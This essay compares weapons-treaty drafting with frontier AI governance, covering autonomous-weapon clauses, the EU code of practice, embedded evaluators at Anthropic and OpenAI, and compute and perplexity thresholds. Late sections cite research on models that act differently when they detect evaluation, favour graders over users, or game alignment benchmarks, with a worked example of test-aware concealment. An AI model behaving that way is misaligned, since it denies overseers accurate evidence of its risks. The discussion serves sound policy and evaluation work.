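Many of the best accounts come from people who took part. Doswald-Beck, Maslen and Herby all worked for the ICRC. *Ending Civilian Suffering* (Docherty, 2010) is a legal account of these treaties, and its author's note says she was "deeply involved" in the process that produced the cluster munition ban. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, the United Nations history of that ban, is by Borrie. Borrie's later thesis draws on the same research, so the two works do not independently confirm each other.

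Borrie acknowledges in the thesis that he has his own views on the weapon, and he leaves some questions unanswered, such as why Japan reversed its position on a ban between mid-2007 and mid-2008. He also does not claim to have found rules that would predict the next case. The leaked American cables are a useful check, but all of them came from the State Department and none from the Defense Department, which had the most to lose from a ban.

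## Drafting clauses for autonomous weapons and military AI

In November 2026 the CCW's members gave themselves two years for the "elaboration" of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", as The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports. Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, expects the work to settle which of these weapons IHL forbids and which it allows with restrictions. Much will depend on a few words in each clause, and earlier weapons rules give some idea of their likely effects. Suppose two delegations propose rival sentences on each of six points.

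### Defining the weapon

- "An autonomous weapon is one that its maker designed to find and attack targets without an operator choosing them."
- "An autonomous weapon is one that can find and attack targets without an operator choosing them."

A ministry whose drones have a rarely used autonomous mode would prefer the sentence about design, because the ministry could describe the mode as a backup. Ireland, which said in Geneva that design was a loophole, would prefer the sentence about capability. The laser protocol supports Ireland's view, because the protocol's design test would have helped to defend a rifle-mounted laser that the US Army described as a device against optical equipment.

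A strict effects test, which would class a weapon as autonomous only once it had chosen a target, would be useless because nobody could apply it before an attack. The September 2026 text instead uses capability, the nearest workable substitute. But Aurel Sari, a lawyer writing for EJIL: Talk!, points out a difficulty in identifying the weapon. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" system, whereas the adopted text describes weapons and components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change with each attack, so nobody can say in advance what the weapon consists of. Read literally, the text could make a radar part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed data to one.

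Drafters could fix most of this by covering only the components a weapon needs to select or attack a target. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would then stay outside the rule, because the battery can fire without it. Drafters could also define the process instead of the hardware, as Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. It exists in the software whichever drone or launcher carries it, so this approach suits networked weapons. However, an inspector would need access to the software to see the profile.

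The adopted definition also requires that the weapon be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair explained that this too depends on capability, so a drone that could kill is covered even if its operators use it only against empty equipment. The chair gave this explanation orally, so a treaty should include it in the text.

### Listing the exclusions

- "This instrument covers every autonomous weapon except those listed in its annex."
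- "This instrument covers autonomous weapons, without prejudice to the later exclusion of certain types."

Governments with missile defences or loitering munitions would favour the open version, which resembles the clause in the December 2025 draft. Campaigners would favour the closed list because they could contest each item. The cluster munition treaty has a closed list, and Lithuania had to leave the treaty to get newer munitions that it considered safer. Under a closed list, a government that wants an exemption has to face public criticism, and it may leave the treaty instead.

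Because the CCW decides by consensus, the starting point matters a great deal. Any member can block an addition to a closed list of exclusions, whereas an open clause lets a member treat its own weapon as a likely exclusion and block any decision to the contrary. The closed list is therefore better, provided that members must reconsider it on a fixed date. It should include the defence of a crewed ship against incoming missiles from the start. That entry should describe the situation and not just name the launcher, because the same launcher might be able to attack a fishing boat.

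### Setting a limit on errors

- "States may use an autonomous weapon only if its software mistakes civilian objects for targets less than once in a thousand times."
- "States may use an autonomous weapon only if its software is adequately reliable in the circumstances of use."

Several governments want a qualifier before the word "predictable". On 2 September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts, Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or a similar word, and the United Kingdom suggested "sufficiently". The chair had just removed "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text required.

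Russia objected that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how to apply them, and it offered to work on definitions. It may have been stalling, but a numerical standard would answer the objection. Manufacturers might also like one, since they could advertise that they had met it. The risk is that their figures would not hold up in use, as happened with the M85, when dud counts in Lebanon contradicted the maker's figure.

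### Testing for one error in a thousand

Suppose the numerical rule is in force and a government wants to approve a drone that hunts tanks. Testers show the recognition software civilian vehicles one at a time and count how often it labels one a tank. By the same arithmetic that required 299 bomblets for a 1% limit, they need 2,995 correct answers in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand. If the software makes one error, they need about 4,740 tests in total, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

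Good software will often fail this test. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a mistake. If the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance is 74%. Manufacturers will therefore want to retest after a failure, but repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. Software exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Testers should register every test before they run it and report the failures.

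The rule must also specify whether it limits errors per civilian vehicle or per attack. Suppose the drone searches a district containing ten tanks and 5,000 civilian vehicles. Under a limit of one error per thousand civilian vehicles, it could attack about five of them. Even if it found every tank, a third of its 15 attacks would be mistakes, yet the software would have met the limit. To keep mistaken attacks below one in a thousand in that district, the software could misidentify only about two civilian vehicles in a million. Proving that would take about 1.5 million trials without an error.

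Test conditions matter just as much. Suppose the software makes one error in 10,000 images in clear weather and one in 100 in fog. If 5% of the test images show fog, it averages about 0.6 errors per thousand, which is within the limit. In a valley that is foggy 30% of the time, it would make about three per thousand. Testing each set of conditions separately would solve this, but covering four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night would take about 72,000 trials across 24 combinations. Thousands of pictures of the same thirty lorries would not count as thousands of trials, because the software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same lorry.

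A software update could invalidate all of these results. An engineer who retrains the software to recognise a new type of tank may also change how it classifies buses. Repeating the same test is easy, but passing it proves little if the engineers have seen which images the software got wrong and corrected those errors. Each update needs to be tested on some images that the engineers have never seen.

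Testing on this scale is largely practical for the recognition software, because a computer can replay 72,000 recordings, whereas each bomblet can be fired only once. It is not practical for the whole weapon, since no army will fly thousands of live attacks for every update. Testers would have to rely on simulations, which the Geneva delegations could not agree about. In a United Nations transcript of 2 September, the chair says that the drafters had changed the wording to limit testing to simulations, so that battlefields would not become testing grounds. Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and Mexico wanted them to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The United Kingdom asked whether simulations were always necessary. Stop Killer Robots had urged caution about relying on "realistic simulations" at all.

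A simulation contains only the difficulties that somebody thought to include. A sensible compromise would use recordings and simulations for most of the tests and check the results with a few hundred live runs. Those live runs would probably expose a simulation that was badly wrong, but even 299 without an error would show only that the error rate in those conditions was below one in a hundred.

Even a perfect test could not show that a particular attack was lawful. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, explains that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object under attack. A commander who knows that rocket launchers are military objects must still verify whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. An error limit can therefore serve as a minimum requirement for approving software for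 use in stated conditions. Weapons below the limit should not automatically be treated as lawful, because that would repeat the mistake of the 1% proposals for cluster munitions.

### Keeping banned weapons for training and countermeasures

- "A state may keep the minimum quantity of banned autonomous weapons necessary for training and countermeasures."
- "A state may keep banned autonomous weapons only at declared sites, for training, testing or countermeasures, and must report each year on how it used them."

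The September text does not ban possession, so it needs no retention clause, but the chair said the subject might return in later negotiations. Australia had been willing to accept a ban on possession on the understanding that negotiators would work out exceptions for countermeasures. Ukraine asked whether the ban was meant to be as absolute as the "never under any circumstances" found in some weapons treaties. Both points were reasonable, because soldiers can learn to jam or deceive an enemy's drones much better if they have some to practise on.

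Defence ministries would probably choose the clause about quantity, and campaigners the one about declared sites. Under a similar clause on quantity in the mine treaty, governments chose very different totals, but outsiders could at least compare them. Totals would mean little for software, which engineers can copy, so limits on where a state keeps the software and what it does with it would be more useful.

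The clause must allow testing, because otherwise a state could not lawfully hold a new weapon long enough to find out whether it complies. A state could abuse this exception by keeping a weapon under trial for years and using it on the enemy, so the clause should set a time limit for trials and ban them in combat.

### Fighting beside allies outside the rule

- "A state may join operations with allies who use banned weapons, provided it does not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice."
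- "A state may join operations with allies who use banned weapons, provided it does not knowingly supply them with target data for those weapons."

The instrument will need a joint-operations clause even if it becomes a CCW protocol, because members can decline individual protocols, so allies may end up with different obligations. The United Kingdom and Canada would probably favour the wording on exclusive control, which comes from Article 21 of the cluster munition treaty. Campaigners would favour the wording on target data.

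Article 21's wording already prevents little, and networks would make it weaker still. If a Canadian radar passes the position of a convoy to an allied system that selects its own targets, the Canadians have requested nothing, yet the attack may depend on their data. The radar operator may not know which weapon will receive the data, so the duty should fall on the commanders who agree to connect the systems. They can ask in advance what the connection will be used for. Allies that lost access to target data might stop sharing their own, which would be a serious loss. An exception for data used to intercept incoming missiles would reduce it.

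### Reviewing weapons after an update

- "States must review any modification that materially affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets."
- "States must retest a weapon after every modification to its targeting software, and review it again if the results change by more than an agreed margin."

The United Kingdom suggested "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use the term. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair adopted it in the 3 September draft because "substantially" was too vague. Stop Killer Robots had earlier wanted the similar word "significant" removed. Russia wanted to delete the clause because it said an ordinary legal review already covers modifications. Pakistan thought that reviewing modifications was more important for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon.

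Pakistan has the better argument, because a government can change what an autonomous weapon does without touching the hardware. A threshold such as "material" would be as vague as the one in the Pentagon's directive, which does not define a substantial change. Nobody can tell in advance whether a software change is material, since a small adjustment may affect only a few rare cases, such as ambulances painted an unusual colour. Automatic retesting would find some of these problems, let lawyers concentrate on the changes that matter, and allow urgent wartime repairs without a long approval process. Small states without a testing laboratory might object to the cost, but they could share one.

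Software that learns during a mission creates the same problem without an update. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its "mission parameters" through machine learning. Those parameters might cover the area and duration of an attack but not the recognition software, in which case the weapon could still change what it identifies as a tank. Test results are of little use unless the recognition software stays fixed until someone retests it.

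The instrument should also require a review meeting by a set date, so that holding it does not depend on any state's consent. Parties to the CCW's incendiary weapons protocol could not get a discussion of how it was working onto an agenda after Russia and Cuba objected.

### How far munitions are a guide

Autonomy is a function, such as a mode in a drone's software, so states cannot count and destroy it as they did mines. Lessons about destroying stockpiles therefore transfer badly, but lessons about wording transfer well, because terms such as "specifically designed" leave even more room for argument when a software setting determines what a weapon does.

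Changes to software after approval weaken the analogy further. An M85 made in 1990 was still essentially the same device when it landed in Lebanon in 2006, so one good study could settle what it did. A study of an autonomous weapon may be out of date within weeks. Cluster duds also result from many small mechanical faults, whereas every drone with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day. Enemies can cause mistakes deliberately with decoys or paint, but nobody in Lebanon was trying to make the bomblets fail. The lesson of the M85 case that still applies is that a test covers only the conditions in which it took place.

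The most serious difference between autonomous weapons and blinding lasers is that the military value of autonomy is rising. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites the laser protocol as proof that early bans work, but it also describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast. Russia sees large advantages in them, whereas the Pentagon had no need for blinding lasers. A general ban is therefore unlikely to win over the states that matter most.

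The comparison with lasers works better for weapons that commanders distrust. The ICRC warns that a weapon becomes much less predictable when its AI can produce different outputs from the same input. Ukraine, which was at war and had strong reason to want effective drones, argued in Geneva that any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable system, and called this common sense. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate could attract the kind of military support that the laser ban had. A ban on targeting people will be much harder to obtain, because armies want these weapons partly to attack enemy soldiers.

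### Who should produce the evidence

Manufacturers have the most data and the strongest reason to present it favourably, while campaigners have little access to it. The partnership behind the M85 study is the best model so far, but it relied on duds that researchers could count on the ground. A drone's wreckage seldom shows whether the software or the operator chose the target.

Investigators would have to rely on records kept by the weapon instead of duds. Pakistan told the group that nobody can investigate an attack unless the weapon's behaviour is traceable and explainable. The United Kingdom described traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision process behind an AI system's output. It thought "explainable" alone would be clearer in the text, but that word would not by itself require anyone to keep records. A separate clause should require the weapon to save what its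 sensors detected, which software version it ran and when a person last intervened. An army would control those records and might withhold them, so the clause should also require the army to give them to the investigators of a suspected violation.

Governments will resist sharing secrets before a weapon enters service. Türkiye stated on 4 September that nothing in the Geneva report should require it to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. A useful test needs none of these. Testers can feed recorded images into sealed software and compare its output with what the images show, just as the Norwegian laboratory could count explosions without asking how the manufacturer had made the fuze.

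The images may be secret, because they reveal what a sensor can see. One solution is for outside statisticians and lawyers to decide before the test which conditions it must include, how to count errors and what result would count as a failure. A defence laboratory would then choose the images and run the test while a few outside experts with security clearances watched. The laboratory would publish the number of trials and errors in each broad set of conditions, such as "towns, at night", without releasing an image or naming the sensor. Officials could remove details that would help an enemy, but they would still have to report any failure.

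Publishing error rates by condition might still help an enemy choose when to attack. In the most sensitive cases, the full results could go to a laboratory in an allied country, since allies already exchange classified information, and the public would learn only whether the weapon had passed. This would be weaker evidence than published results, because allies may hesitate to embarrass each other. The outside experts should at least be free to disclose that a government had refused them access or changed the test after seeing the results.

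The December 2025 draft encouraged governments to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom considered this the most valuable part of the draft's paragraph on legal reviews. Shared test methods would be a natural next step and need not wait for a treaty. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Testing is a good place to start connecting them, because the same recognition software might guide a drone or recommend targets to an officer. The software could mistake a bus for a troop carrier in either use, although the Geneva definition may cover only the drone.

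## Drafting rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single model can draft an essay, find flaws in a bank's software or suggest targets to an officer, so negotiators cannot define it by its purpose, as they did with lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The company that owns a model usually runs it in its own data centres and holds most of the evidence about what it does. Even so, since 2025 the EU has published a code of practice for these models, two American companies have given outside assessors access, and a group of governments has signed a declaration on AI safety alongside the companies.

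### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show compliance another way.

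The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the drafting, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and officials could comment on the drafts. The companies that make the models also met the chairs in separate workshops, and some campaigners complained that this gave the companies an unfair advantage. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Outsiders could therefore follow the changes, as they could with Ireland's declaration on explosive weapons.

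The early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Groups working on fundamental rights objected to the removal of discrimination from the required list. A shorter list is easier to enforce, but the change left companies to judge whether discrimination was serious enough to examine.

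The code also has an exemption from outside testing. Signatories must have independent evaluators examine a model with systemic risk, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Either reason is enough, whereas a weapon must meet all five conditions in the cluster munition treaty to escape the ban. The second reason makes sense while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies an incentive to search half-heartedly.

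By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, much as a state can choose which CCW protocols to join. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which makes the code stronger than a political declaration.

### The military exclusion

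The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, excluded only systems for military purposes. Member governments added defence and national security in their own version in 2022, and the final text kept both. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the governments had a legal argument for excluding it as well as an interest in doing so.

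The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act for the civilian product. But Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a separate version of Claude, and a European ministry could ask for the same. A version built only for defence would probably be outside the Act, even if its maker had removed some of the civilian version's safeguards. Lawyers could dispute this, because the exemption refers to AI "systems" and the Act has separate rules for the models inside them.

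### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For years, companies have let outsiders test their models, usually from a distance and on the companies' terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would go further and embed evaluators with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October. It said the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions.

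OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), whose terms are narrower.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
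| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may reveal about the limits | That the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |
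| Further restriction | None published in its reports | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see what the public cannot. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let Apollo announce that OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee said, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

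Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

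The Anthropic arrangement has already shown that a right to publish does not guarantee that readers will see the most important evidence. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company cannot veto the team's reports. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole text, yet it redacted nothing. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report, so it contained fewer secrets.

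Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a better reason than most for commercial secrecy, since faster competition is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas anyone who doubted the dud counts in Lebanon could go to the same fields and count again.

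OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often accept such delays, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker when an assessor finds that the company has broken its own safety rules, because publishing the finding doesn't help attackers.

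### Do assessors with access become dependent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervision, because a bank cannot expel a government supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

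Rules and disclosure can help evaluators manage conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems, and Transluce itself holds no shares in developers. Transluce also discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. Those figures are uncomfortable for an organisation now assessing Anthropic's main rival, but disclosing them lets readers allow for bias in either direction.

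METR's conduct since Gyges wrote in September is better evidence than any policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding the company is unlikely to have welcomed.

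This answers the charge that friendly evaluators will always flatter their hosts, but not the objection that companies can revoke access. The researchers in Lebanon did not need the manufacturer's permission to count duds. An assessor who offends an AI company may not be invited back, and the public might never learn which questions the assessor decided not to ask. A law giving assessors a right of entry would remove that pressure. Until such a law exists, a contract could set the length of access and require the company to explain publicly any decision to end it early.

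Assessors who are given access can also become contractors. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This work is useful, but the public should not count it as oversight.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments, AI companies and researchers hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France agreed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). A year earlier, Google had accepted the more detailed EU code, which was backed by law.

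Its firmest promise is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first condition lets a company decide that a model is not risky enough to test, which it can hardly know without testing. The second makes a company's current practice the standard, so OpenAI's narrow access and Anthropic's broader access would both satisfy it.

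In another, stricter paragraph, the signatories jointly commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to credible third-party evaluation. A government could rely on that paragraph if it passed a law on outside testing. Without such a law, there may be no standard to comply with, and the government would have to rely on the qualified promise. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk.

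Even the list of priorities differs between versions of the declaration. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. Someone may have removed the word or added it late, or the Canadian government may have posted an outdated draft. Only dated drafts would show which of these happened, and whether a particular government or company had asked for the change.

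### Counting computations

A limit on frontier models has to be based on something measurable. The EU's AI Act uses training computation, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and cross the threshold after about 29 days.

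A company can calculate this figure before training begins, and an outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates can estimate it. The Act also counts the computing spent on later training, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by moving work from one stage to another. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the number or designate a model below it. A company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

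### Perplexity as a limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, based on perplexity. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions still are on text that was not in its training data.

To calculate a model's perplexity on a text, evaluators multiply together the probabilities it gave to each word that actually came next, invert the product, and take the *N*th root, where *N* is the number of words. If four words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a rule limiting capability would set a minimum perplexity.

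Under the proposal described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own figures would help competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power. It measures the result of training, so a company that trains more efficiently gets a lower perplexity from the same chips.

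Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but he saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. It is also easy to game, and a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

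Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of the first drawback using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the uncapped stage, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. Kaplan's objection is therefore a good argument against relying on perplexity alone, but a cap that could slow progress by up to half is still worth having.

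Companies could easily game the test if they ran it themselves. They normally want low perplexity, but under a cap, a company near the limit would want higher perplexity and could get it by leaving material similar to the test passages out of its training data. Outside assessors could prevent the simplest tricks by keeping the test passages secret and running the calculation themselves.

### The 1% problem again

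A perplexity limit resembles the proposed 1% failure rate for cluster munitions. Each is a single figure that looks objective and that the manufacturer is best placed to produce. Perplexity is easier to measure because a computer can repeat the calculation exactly, whereas a munition's failure rate can depend on whether it lands on gravel or mud. But the failure rate counts the dangerous objects themselves. Perplexity is only a clue to what a model can do, which is in turn only a clue to what it will do.

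Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. It also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models follow their developers' intentions, outsiders can hardly tell whether the model simply learned to game them in training.

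Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers would see the action only 0.1% of the time. The model would have a 74% chance of getting through 299 tests without a mistake, compared with 5% for a bomblet with the same true failure rate. More tests would not help, because they would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate in tests, not the 1% rate in real tasks. The M85 bomblet did badly in Lebanon because the ground was different from the test range, but it could not detect a test and behave differently.

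Both cases call for evidence from use. Apollo's pilot will look for models trying to undermine their developers' controls, both in tests and during OpenAI's internal work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that perplexity does not measure, and will set its own priorities within it. Records of real work are the closest equivalent to counting duds in the field, although a model might notice that it is being monitored there too.

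### Which drafting lessons carry over

Joint evidence-gathering is the part of weapons rule-making that carries over best to AI. METR's work with four companies in early 2026 and the embedded teams since then have produced findings that neither side could have published credibly alone. But these findings are subject to Cotra's warning that the science of measuring loss of control is too young for anyone to "audit" compliance, and that standards cannot develop while the evidence stays hidden. An assessor's private judgement is better than nothing, but other researchers cannot correct it.

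The practice of publishing drafts also carries over from weapons rules to AI. Because the EU code's drafts were published, critics could object to the change on discrimination before it was final, while nobody outside could object to a clause in the Pentagon's contracts. Drafting in public carries little risk, since a sentence about outside testing reveals no secrets about how to train a model.

Drafters could also borrow the cluster munition treaty's method of requiring several conditions at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. A rule could exempt a model from outside assessment only if its training used less than a stated amount of computing, its perplexity was above a stated figure, and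 AI did less than a stated share of the developer's research. An efficiently trained model would fail the perplexity condition, and one that owed its ability to heavy reinforcement learning would probably fail the computing condition. The rule would also catch some harmless models, and people would argue about how to measure AI's share of research, but a company would have to get around three measures instead of one.

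The methods used to monitor weapons rules work poorly for frontier AI. Campaigners can visit minefields and count the stockpiles that governments declare, but an AI model is a file, and the most advanced models may exist only inside a company. Transluce's terms forbid it to publish results on those models. A monitor without access could test only what the company had released, months after the risky decisions were made.

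Knowledge about frontier AI is also more concentrated than knowledge about munitions was. Norway could check a manufacturer's claims because it had a defence laboratory, an artillery range and its own stock of M85s. Few governments can train a frontier model to study how it behaves, so they depend on the companies or on small groups such as METR. This concentration helps in one way, because only a few firms need to agree to a rule. But one or two refusals can leave out much of the field, as the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call shows.

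The largest gap is in defence. The Paris Call does not mention military use, the EU's Act excludes it, and the Geneva text covers only autonomous weapons. A European army could therefore use a model that recommends targets to an officer, and none of the three would apply, although international humanitarian law would still govern each attack. Drafters could narrow the gap by making the duty to test begin when a model is trained, before anyone decides who will buy it. A defence ministry could also require its suppliers to show that the civilian version had passed an outside assessment, and to repeat the tests on whatever they changed for the army.
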